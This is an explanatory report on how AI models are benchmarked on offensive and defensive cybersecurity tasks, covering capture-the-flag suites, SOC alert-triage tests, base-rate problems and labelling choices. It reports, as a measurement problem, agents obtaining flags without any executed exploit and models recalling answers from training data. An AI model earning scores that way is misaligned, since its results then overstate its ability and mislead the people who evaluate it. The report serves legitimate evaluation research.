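# Uneven benchmark coverage of offensive and defensive security tasks

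## What do attackers and defenders do, and how is an AI model tested on it?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized access. Researchers who test AI models on it distinguish offensive tasks, which involve breaking into a system (for example, by finding and exploiting a flaw in a program), from defensive tasks, which involve preventing, detecting, investigating or repairing a break-in. They measure how good a model is at either kind with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models' results can be compared.

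So far, benchmarks test attack more than defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes a field that mostly measures how far a model can get at hacking on a generous budget. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) objects that the teams who protect real organisations spend most of their time on defence. The imbalance matters because, as *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) explains, policymakers and AI companies want these results to manage cyber risk.

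### One intrusion, from both sides

An imaginary furniture retailer has a web shop, three hundred laptops and a server full of customer records. The shop pastes whatever a customer types into the search box straight into a database command, and an intruder uses this flaw to gain control of the web server. A file there contains an administrator's password that also works on other machines, and over the following week the intruder logs in to a dozen of them. Security people call this spread "lateral movement". Then one night the intruder copies the customer records to a computer abroad.

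The retailer's programmers could have removed the flaw beforehand by patching the search box. They could also have used secure refactoring, which means restructuring working code to remove a whole class of flaws without changing what the code does. If the shop pastes customers' text into database commands in forty places, the programmers would move all forty to one routine that keeps text and commands apart. Both a patch and a refactoring must close the hole without breaking other functions, such as the checkout. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US standards agency NIST, classes this sort of protective work as general risk management, which supports the response to an incident without being part of it.

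Once the shop is running, its machines produce telemetry, the logs and event records of who logged in, from where, and which programs started. Detection engineering is the writing and testing of rules that flag malicious activity in telemetry. One rule might raise an alert whenever the web server starts a program for the first time. That would probably catch the intruder, but it would also raise an alert every time the programmers update the shop. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for spotting attacks in network traffic, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which people believe widens coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload, as do rules that lump failed attacks together with successful ones.

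Somebody then has to triage the alerts, which means deciding whether to dismiss each one or escalate it to someone who will investigate. Suppose a rule fires at three in the morning because the administrator's account has logged in to eight machines. The administrator may be installing updates. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) for *99% False Positives* call such a case a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity has an innocent explanation, which takes knowledge of the organisation to see. The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrongly dismissed attack carries on undetected, while a needless escalation takes up the time of people who already have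 too many alerts.

A patient intruder may set off no alert, for instance by logging in during office hours and only to machines the administrator uses. Threat hunting is the search through telemetry for intruders that no alert has revealed. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) recommends it for finding adversaries who get past routine detection, as an addition for teams whose incident response is already mature.

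Incident response begins when the retailer knows it has an intruder. Responders work out what the intruder did, contain the damage (for example, by cutting off affected machines or stopping malicious programs) and restore the systems. This can be slow. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a real case from November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. An attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and within two minutes had downloaded three files to it. The server then began scanning and attacking other machines, and its login attempts alone set off 1,069 alerts. Analysts blocked the server's traffic, confirmed that a downloaded file was malicious and suspended related servers. They were still restoring an image of the machine for forensic study on 23 December,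 six weeks later. Across the attacks in the centre's records, the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

### A day in a security operations centre

In many organisations, a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for signs of attack, does most of this work, apart from the programming. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes teams that typically have two to ten members and mostly operate around the clock. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), Tier 1 analysts usually do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work.

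*Ask Me Anything* (Filar, Seymour and Park, 2017) describes an ordinary analyst shift, based on interviews and observation. It starts with a handover, when the outgoing analysts list open alerts and say who is working on what. The new shift then monitors security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers telemetry and alerts from across the organisation, and takes alerts as they come. Junior analysts usually have little or no authority to act on a suspicious alert, so they open a case and pass it to someone more senior. The shift ends with a report for the next team. Filar and colleagues estimate that triage takes half the time, opening incidents a quarter, and handover and report-writing an eighth each. These figures are nine years old and come from researchers at a security vendor, so they are best treated as rough.

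Very few of the alerts that reach a SOC relate to a successful attack. Some of the alarms that Moosmann and colleagues collected from a European SOC were triggered by a scheduled scan from the company's own security scanner, ordinary traffic from its developers and a laptop with an unsteady Wi-Fi connection. At the Illinois centre, where the SOC has nine members, Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% related to a successful attack, 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from failed attempts. These proportions will differ elsewhere because the centre runs an unusually open research network and the count leaves out alerts from individual machines.

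Triage is hard even for a very accurate analyst or program because so few alerts are real. If 0.01% of a day's 100,000 alerts are real, that is ten alerts. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly passes 1% of the rest will also send analysts about a thousand harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues attribute alert fatigue, the persistent overload of analysts, partly to this imbalance.

### How a benchmark run works

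The simplest security benchmarks are quizzes. The model answers questions from memory, often multiple-choice, on topics such as known attack techniques. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) criticise much of the earlier work for testing models this way, since a model can do well by recalling facts without showing that it can investigate. In an agentic benchmark, the model has to act, and the result of each action affects what it should do next.

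Testers let a model act by putting it in an agent harness, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. In Zhang and colleagues' harness for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model starts each round by reading its instructions and a short memory of recent steps, then produces a command. The harness executes the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the memory. The run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and, for most models, 2,000 of output (a token is a few characters of text). Kassianik and colleagues instead limited spending, usually to $2.10 per attempt, and counted an overrun as a failure.

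Results vary by chance from run to run, so testers repeat runs, and how they combine the results affects the score. In the original Cybench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges with one try at each. With three tries and only the best one counted, the same model in the same harness solved 17.5%. Kassianik and colleagues average over three runs instead. A published percentage therefore depends on the harness, the budget and the rule for repeats as well as on the model.

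### The flag and the answer key

The standard offensive test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a puzzle that the player solves by breaking a prepared target and returning a hidden string, the flag. Cybench took its 40 from competitions between human teams. In one, the target is a website whose login demands several one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of the site's code, which contains a dummy flag, and network access to a running version with the real one. The code gives away a username and password, and it has a bug that lets a visitor skip the one-time passwords. An agent that spots both can log in and read the flag, and the grader only has to compare two strings. Difficulty has a natural measure too, the time the first human team needed, which for Cybench's challenges ran from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. (Trend lines for AI hacking rest on a similar idea, the time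 horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability.)

Defensive investigations have no flag to find, so someone must write an answer key. Kassianik and colleagues ran offensive and defensive tests in the same harness and changed only the tools. For defence, they used the first edition of Boss of the SOC, a training competition that the log-software company Splunk released in 2017. Its scenarios are a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company.

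| | Cybench | Boss of the SOC, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Offensive, 39 challenges | Defensive, 31 questions about two incidents |
| Starting point | A vulnerable target and an instruction to find the flag | A question, usually with the answers to earlier ones |
| Tools | Command line and Python | The same, plus log search and a limited number of outside look-ups |
| Correct answer | The flag | The fact in the official key |
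| Score | One or zero | Points, less a deduction for each hint that follows a wrong answer |

Wu and colleagues based their answer key on the structure of an investigation. They staged eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company's cloud systems and collected 57 tables of logs. An analyst who starts from one alert looks at the accounts, machines and addresses in it, searches for other events that involve them, and continues from those events. Wu and colleagues therefore drew a graph that links every alert to the things it mentions, and wrote questions that start at one alert and have their answer several links away. A correct answer earns 1, but a wrong one can still earn 0.4 if it contains the last finding before the answer, another 0.16 for the finding before that, and less for each earlier step. They accept that other routes through the logs may lead to the same answer, which is a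 reason to grade what the agent found rather than how it found it.

Triage needs another kind of grader because the answer is a verdict. In ALERT-BENCH, built by Tsegai and colleagues, the agent starts from a single alert, decides what to search for in four days of replayed telemetry, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. The grader compares the verdict with a hidden label. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to an attack and 1,022 do not, so an agent that dismissed everything would be right 82% of the time and would miss the whole attack. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and Tsegai and colleagues report the share of missed attacks separately.

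A correct verdict can follow a poor investigation. When Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 working analysts real alarms from their own SOC, the analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations named the actual cause. A grader that checks only an AI agent's verdicts would miss the same gap. An agent is less likely to capture a flag for the wrong reasons, but Zhang and colleagues note that a CTF typically demonstrates a single skill in a self-contained setting, whereas a real intrusion may chain many flaws together. Some testers therefore use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent must carry out or resist a multi-step attack.

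### Refusal, contamination and saturation

Model providers train and filter their models to refuse some hacking requests, and benchmarks usually count a refusal as a failure. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts, so its 0% score reflects its safeguards rather than its skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% under the same rules, then 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account.

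Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers. Boss of the SOC has been public for years, so Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by also giving several models the questions without logs or tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Some of GPT-5.5's high score in the full test may therefore come from memory.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for their results to show which is better. In the original 2024 test of Cybench, the best model solved 17.5% of the challenges, with one try at each. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 was solving 94.1%, though some of the rise came from looser limits and three submissions per attempt.

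### Work that serves both sides

Some security skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. The clearest case is finding flaws. An intruder can break in through the retailer's faulty search box, but a programmer who notices the fault first can repair it. Companies also pay for penetration tests, in which experts attack a system to show its owner where it is weak. Zhang and colleagues call their hacking agent dual-use for this reason, and compare it to the automated penetration-testing tools that defenders already use. Their 40 challenges include some in forensics, which is defensive work. Most of what a SOC does seems much less dual-use. For example, being able to tell an administrator's overnight updates from an attack is of little use to an intruder.

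Comparing the number of attack and defence tests requires deciding which group flaw-finding belongs to. Cai and colleagues classify finding unknown flaws as attack and writing patches as defence. A benchmark such as BountyBench does not fit clearly into either group, because its agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in the same real software.

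## How uneven is the coverage?

By a simple count, benchmarks that test only attack outnumber those that test only defence by more than three to one. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, lists eleven representative benchmarks on which agents do security work. Seven test attack, two test defence and two test both.

The attack benchmarks are fairly similar. Cybench, HackSynth, NYU-CTF-Bench and AutoPenBench all use capture-the-flag challenges, though AutoPenBench adds flaws from real software. The PentestGPT benchmark splits penetration tests into 182 sub-tasks. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit 40 severe flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. The 15 challenges in 3CB follow ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. The defensive benchmarks are Wu and colleagues' ExCyTIn-Bench, which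 tests investigation, and CFA-Bench, in which agents examine network traffic and logs from 20 attack cases.

Coverage is nearly even when measured by tasks instead of benchmarks. The seven attack benchmarks contain 710 tasks, and the two defence benchmarks contain 609. But 589 of those 609 are ExCyTIn-Bench questions about the same eight staged attacks.

The list has dated quickly. Xu and colleagues mainly searched literature from 2022 to 2025, and every best score they record comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini Ultra 1.0, all several generations old. The list's eleven entries are also a small part of the field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity tests to make a cyber version of the group's general index of model ability, because the general index draws on almost none.

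More tests of offensive skills have appeared since the survey's cut-off. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes a large exploit-building benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley also runs CyberGym, which according to the security vendor TrendAI (2026) contains 1,507 confirmed flaws from 188 open-source projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran 18 models on a live test network for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest of them.

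The survey's list of agent benchmarks also leaves out quizzes, which are much larger. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing tests with new ones. Its four sets of hacking challenges contain 117 tasks in total, while its three sets of multiple-choice and similar questions contain about 14,500, on subjects that include phishing emails and intelligence about attackers. So models have answered many questions about defence without having to carry it out. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models got about 70% on security knowledge but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in contests where each side attacks its opponents' services while patching its own.

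### Four tasks with a reputation for neglect

As of December 2026, benchmarks now cover two of the four tasks usually cited as defensive work that nobody measures, alert triage and detection engineering. Incident response is partly covered, and secure refactoring is still largely unmeasured.

Xu and colleagues list no benchmark of alert triage. ALERT-BENCH, which appeared only in 2026, is a proper test of it, but one test is not much for a task that Filar and colleagues estimate takes up about half of an analyst's shift.

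Detection engineering has had more attention than its reputation suggests, at least by number of models tested. The threat-intelligence company GreyNoise has tested 46 models on network detections, file detections and attack forensics. For threat hunting, Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the vendor Simbian tested 11 models on finding chains of attack techniques in telemetry, and none passed. Both companies sell security products, so a second test of each kind from somebody else would be useful.

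Incident response involves several tasks, and benchmarks concentrate on establishing what the intruder did. ExCyTIn-Bench and CFA-Bench both test this, as does Kassianik and colleagues' run of the Boss of the SOC competition. Models also continue to be scored on this task. Microsoft (2025) describes ExCyTIn-Bench as a way for its security product teams to monitor the performance and cost of different models. Containing the damage and restoring the systems get much less attention. Xu and colleagues include mean time to respond among the common measures of security agents, but none of the eleven benchmarks they list has it as the headline result. Cai and colleagues' SOC-bench is one attempt to cover more of what a SOC does.

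Malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence also support all of this work. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) covers both, and security experts on its team picked them as essential to defence. CTIBench, a question set in CAIBench, also covers threat intelligence. CyberSOCEval and CTIBench are quizzes rather than agentic tests.

Secure refactoring is the main gap. Repair already has benchmarks. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), for example, built *SEC-bench* from real flaws for which they had both a working demonstration and a validated patch. But each task in a repair benchmark normally concerns one known flaw. In the furniture retailer's shop, with its forty unsafe database commands, an agent could pass by fixing the search box and leaving the other thirty-nine unchanged. A refactoring benchmark would have to check all forty and confirm that the shop still worked. The survey has no such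 category, and neither do the larger collections that Cisco and the testing company Artificial Analysis released in late 2026.

The inventory below combines the survey's nine single-purpose benchmarks with later ones. A benchmark with several kinds of task appears under each kind. The counts are minimums, as Epoch AI's 34 additions show.

| Task | Benchmarks | What the model does | Earliest | Scores for successive models |
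|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag and penetration-testing challenges | 8: PentestGPT, Cybench, HackSynth, AutoPenBench, NYU-CTF-Bench, 3CB, CAIBench, Sec-ACE | Acts | 2024 | Yes, on Cybench since 2024 |
| Exploiting a vulnerable program | 4: CVE-Bench, BountyBench, ExploitGym, Sec-ACE | Acts | 2025 | Yes, on Sec-ACE |
| Multi-step intrusion | 2: the UK institute's ranges, Cyber Weapon Index | Acts | 2026 or earlier | Yes, on both |
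| Finding flaws | 4: CyberGym, BountyBench, Cyber Weapon Index, Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Acts | 2025 | Yes, on CyberGym |
| Repairing flaws | 4: BountyBench, SEC-bench, Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Sec-ACE | Acts | 2025 | Yes, on Sec-ACE |
| Investigating an intrusion | 5: ExCyTIn-Bench, CFA-Bench, Boss of the SOC, Sec-ACE, GreyNoise index | Mostly acts, then answers | 2025 | Yes, on Sec-ACE |
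| Malware and threat-intelligence analysis | 2: CTIBench, CyberSOCEval | Answers questions | 2024 | Several models at a time |
| Alert triage | 1: ALERT-BENCH | Searches, then gives a verdict | 2026 | Too new for a series |
| Detection engineering | 1: GreyNoise index | Writes detections | 2026 | 46 models |
| Threat hunting | 1: Simbian's benchmark | Searches telemetry | 2026 | 11 models in its first round |
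| Secure refactoring | None | | | |

Much of the imbalance comes from the benchmarks' different ages. Agents were being tested on capture-the-flag challenges in 2024, while triage, detection engineering and hunting got their benchmarks in 2026. Only the older tests have scores for models from GPT-4o through those of 2026. When a task has only one benchmark, any quirk in it also affects everything known about the task, a problem capture-the-flag challenges no longer have.

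### Sec-ACE, counted three ways

On 2 December 2026, Cisco's AI security group released a benchmark meant to put attack and defence side by side. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 challenges in four families and scores 28 models on them; no model led in all four. Agents solve capture-the-flag challenges (some from recent Google competitions), exploit live vulnerable systems, investigate intrusions, and patch real flaws in widely used open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), gives the sizes of the families. The 37 investigations contain 325 scored questions, so their share of the benchmark depends heavily on whether one counts investigations or questions.

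| Family | Challenges | Share | Scored items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 850 | 65.7% | 850 | 53.7% |
| Live exploitation | 229 | 17.7% | 229 | 14.5% |
| Investigation | 37 | 2.9% | 325 | 20.5% |
| Repair | 178 | 13.8% | 178 | 11.3% |
| Total | 1,294 | | 1,582 | |

Investigation makes up 2.9% of the challenges, about 21% of the scored items, and one of the four families, so comparing models family by family gives it a quarter of the weight. If repair also counts as defence, the defensive share is 17% of challenges, 32% of scored items, or half of the families. One could accurately describe the release as heavily tilted towards attack or as evenly balanced, depending on what is counted.

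None of these figures is wrong, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how many different intrusions the agents have faced should use 37. Questions about the same intrusion are likely to succeed or fail together, since an agent that misidentifies the first compromised machine may then get the next several answers wrong. Statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters like this. If each cluster has *m* questions, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a cluster, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

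*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Sec-ACE averages 8.8 questions per investigation. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, its 325 questions are worth about 97 independent ones. With no correlation they are worth all 325, and with perfect correlation they are worth 37.

The 2.9% probably exaggerates the imbalance in one respect, because it counts an investigation that supports nine questions as one challenge, even though it takes more work than most capture-the-flag puzzles. The time a human expert would need might be the fairest unit, but the published breakdown counts only challenges and questions.

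### The same skill under two labels

These counts are only right if the tasks are labelled correctly, and forensics is the easiest label to get wrong. Cybench groups its forensics puzzles with web hacking and exploitation, as do CAIBench's capture-the-flag sets. If only one in ten of Sec-ACE's capture-the-flag challenges were forensics, there would be 85 of them, over twice the number of investigations. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the puzzles resemble investigations, because a player knows that the file hides a flag, while an analyst who opens a log often doesn't know whether anything happened.

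Counting penetration testing as defence would shift the numbers further. Xu and colleagues list PentestGPT and AutoPenBench among the attack benchmarks, but they also discuss both in their chapter on defence, as ways for an organisation to find its own weaknesses. Four of their seven attack benchmarks, including Cybench, are labelled "penetration testing". Moving those four would change the count from seven attack and two defence benchmarks to three attack and six defence. The original count is more sensible, since hardly anyone would call Cybench a defence benchmark, but it depends on how penetration testing is classified, which differs between chapters of the survey.

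Whether a task counts as offensive or defensive is least settled for flaw-finding. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes a benchmark of the "offensive lifecycle" that includes finding memory bugs and static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Programmers also routinely run static analysis on their own code. TrendAI presents CyberGym as an exploit benchmark, while Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a version of it in an index of defence.

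That index, the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, came out in September 2026. It combines three tests:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks in which a model audits a real open-source project for a flaw in a described area, then patches it without breaking the software.
- DeepsecBench-AA compares the flaws that a model finds in application code with a list that experts have verified.
- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks, each from a different project written in C or C++, in which a model finds a memory flaw, reproduces it and patches it.

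Artificial Analysis never asks a model to build a working exploit. It plans to add incident response to its index, which at launch had no tasks involving telemetry, alerts or intruders.

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, from August 2026, is the average of two scores. One measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage intrusion, from scouting the network to fully controlling it, both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen checks the result against network traffic and security logs, so a model cannot earn points by claiming success. The other score measures how well a model finds flaws in two compiled programs without the source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large software library with a real, previously unreported flaw.

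Finding flaws is therefore half of Booz Allen's index of attack and part of every test in Artificial Analysis's index of defence. Booz Allen gives models compiled code, which is often all an outsider has, while Artificial Analysis gives them source code, as an employer would. But Artificial Analysis takes its tasks from open-source projects, whose code attackers can also read. The two indexes differ more clearly in the step after finding a flaw, which is patching in two of Artificial Analysis's tests and breaking into a network in Booz Allen's.

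How flaw-finding is labelled affects which model looks more dangerous. In Booz Allen's original ranking, which a later addendum with newer models partly supersedes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 38 for both flaw-finding and intrusion, an average of 38. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22 for flaw-finding and 50 for intrusion, an average of 36. Kimi K3 therefore ranked higher as a "cyber weapon", but a reader who regards flaw-finding as neutral and counts only intrusion would reverse the order.

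The two indices, one labelled attack and the other defence, do not cover the two sides equally. Neither tests whether a model can triage an alert, write a detection rule or work out what an intruder did, which is most of the daily work of a SOC.

### What the laboratories report

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The tests in these cards matter more than most benchmark papers because companies use them when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Cybench has been the common benchmark. Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the UK and US government institutes used it to test models before release. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe it as widely adopted among AI companies.

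Reporting on the strongest recent models seems to have moved from puzzles to exploits, with little added coverage of defence. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho gathered the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have results on the UK institute's cyber ranges, which also test attack.

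This evidence covers a few prominent models and mixes the companies' own tests with outside ones. It doesn't include a count of the tests in the latest system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, any of which could easily include a defensive test. The emphasis on attack would also be reasonable in a system card, which is meant to warn about what a model could do if misused. But a SOC manager who wants to know whether a model can triage alerts has little to consult besides ALERT-BENCH.

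## Why are there more tests of attack than of defence?

Tests of attack are probably more common mainly because attacks are easier to score. A captured flag shows at once that an agent broke in, and a program can check flags thousands of times for almost nothing. Defence is harder to score because a month without a known break-in may only mean that nobody competent tried, or that somebody got in unnoticed.

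*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes an asymmetry in which an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. This makes some claims about defence very hard to correct. One break-in refutes the claim that a set of precautions is enough, but refuting the claim that a precaution is necessary would require showing that a system is secure without it, which nobody can do.

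Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the technology research firm Futurum, argues in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* that training and benchmarking AI both depend on an "oracle", an easy and repeatable test of whether an attempt worked. Attackers have one because an exploit either runs or doesn't, but confirming that an alert is real usually takes knowledge of the organisation and some human judgement. Montenegro concludes that the gap between attack and defence is structural, and expects better models to widen it about as often as they narrow it.

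That seems too strong. Montenegro's own list of checkable defensive work includes patching a specific hole and segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely through it. Testers who stage an attack also know which alerts came from it, which let Wu and colleagues write an answer key for ExCyTIn-Bench. Herley's asymmetry applies to whether a network is secure, but not to whether a particular alert came from the testers' own attack. Testers still lack an easy way to make such tests realistic.

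Flags are also weaker proof of a successful attack than they seem. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges and looked for a step that exploited the target before the flag appeared. They found one for only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, with Cybench lowest. Some of the other flags were still legitimately solved. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled only nine from training. Still, counting only flags with an executed attack behind them lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the ranking. A simple keyword check couldn't separate these flags from the rest, so Milner and colleagues needed AI judges to read whole transcripts, which takes more work than checking a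 flag.

### Private logs and staged ones

Anyone can download the raw material for an attack benchmark. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software for crashes, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. The Chinese company Xiaomi used this data to train its models, and its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) says no other security task has as much.

Logs of real intrusions are much harder to get, because they contain personal data and show outsiders where an organisation is weak. *CORTEX* (2025), a study of AI agents for alert triage, used a dataset whose providers had already replaced personal information with pseudonyms. CrowdStrike, a security company that observes trillions of events a day on its customers' systems, argues in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that AI laboratories have no comparable access and that tests built on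 synthetic scenarios predict real performance poorly.

Academic work supports the worry about artificial data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 90% had at least some sampling bias, meaning that the data didn't represent the real problem. It also demonstrated the effect on detectors of malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, one detector caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%, although its overall accuracy barely changed. In the first test, one of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

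ALERT-BENCH has a similar weakness. According to Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of its 225 attack alerts come from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, without opening a log. On a busy public website, broken links and faulty software would almost certainly set off the same rules. The agents don't know about this shortcut, so the benchmark still tests whether they investigate. But a tool tuned on the benchmark could score very well and then fail in a real SOC.

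Tsegai and colleagues used only one of the eight recorded scenarios available, the one with the fewest alerts, to keep repeated tests of several agent designs manageable.

### Ten real alerts in ten thousand

Triage is hard to do and hard to test because real attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a SOC's 10,000 alerts are real, and a system correctly classifies 99% of the real alerts and 99% of the harmless ones. On average, it escalates 9.9 real alerts and 99.9 harmless ones, so analysts receive about 110 alerts, of which 9% are real.

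In general, if π is the share of alerts that are real, *r* the share of real alerts that the system escalates, and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it escalates by mistake, then the share of escalated alerts that are real, called the precision, is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Changing only π gives very different results for the same 99% system:

| Real alerts among 10,000 | Real alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision |
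|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% |

The top row shows a benchmark with equal numbers of real and harmless alerts, on which the system looks nearly perfect. The bottom row is close to the rate that Yang and colleagues measured at the Illinois supercomputing centre.

Security researchers have long known about this. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would learn to ignore them.

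Balanced tests are still in use. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports results for a triage set of 50 real and 50 false alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96%, catching all 50 real alerts but wrongly escalating four of the false ones. At that 8% error rate, a system handling 10,000 alerts, of which 10 were real, would escalate about 800 false alerts, and only 1.2% of the alerts it escalated would be real. GPT-5 scored 98% and made no mistakes on the 50 false alerts, but a system that wrongly escalates nearly 6% of false alerts would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 false alerts with no mistakes.

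An unbalanced test can also mislead if its share of attacks is far higher than in practice. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts are real attacks. The best system, which Tsegai and colleagues designed themselves, caught 96.9% of these, and their published scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, for a precision of about 95%. With the same error rates and 10 real attacks in 10,000 alerts, the precision would be about 8%. The error rates might be higher or lower in another network.

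Testers understandably add extra attacks to keep their tests small. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a test with 50 real alerts needs 50,000 alerts in all, and an agent would have to investigate every one. Instead of running a test that large, testers can publish separate error rates for real and harmless alerts, as *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* does, and let each SOC apply its own share of real alerts. The test still needs thousands of harmless alerts to measure the error rate on them properly.

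Capture-the-flag benchmarks are even more selective, since every target has a flaw. This matters less for attack than for defence because a failed attack usually costs little. An attacker who breaks into one shop in a hundred may still make a profit, whereas a security operations centre has to pay someone to read every false alarm.

### When the analysts may be wrong

Testers could avoid staging attacks by having analysts label real alerts, but analysts make many mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of incident investigation, experienced analysts catch roughly 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At those rates, analysts labelling the 10,000 alerts above would mark about nine real alerts as attacks, along with 2,000 to 3,000 harmless ones. This is a rough illustration, since the rates are approximate and might not hold for the easy cases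 that make up much of a day's alerts. A reliable answer key would still need several reviewers per alert and a way to settle their disagreements.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether an alert is malicious. The report format in *CORTEX* has an "Undetermined" category, which it places among the alerts that need no action, but another security operations centre might reasonably escalate them. Arp and colleagues describe the same difficulty with malware, where researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many virus scanners and isn't always consistent.

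Testers of defence must also decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, a choice that Cybench's scoring doesn't require. *SIR-Bench* uses a score with an adjustable weight, and its reported human result counts catching attacks three times as heavily as avoiding false alarms. A bank and a small retailer with one analyst on duty could sensibly choose different weights, which might change which model ranks first.

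### Ready-made puzzles and tests for danger

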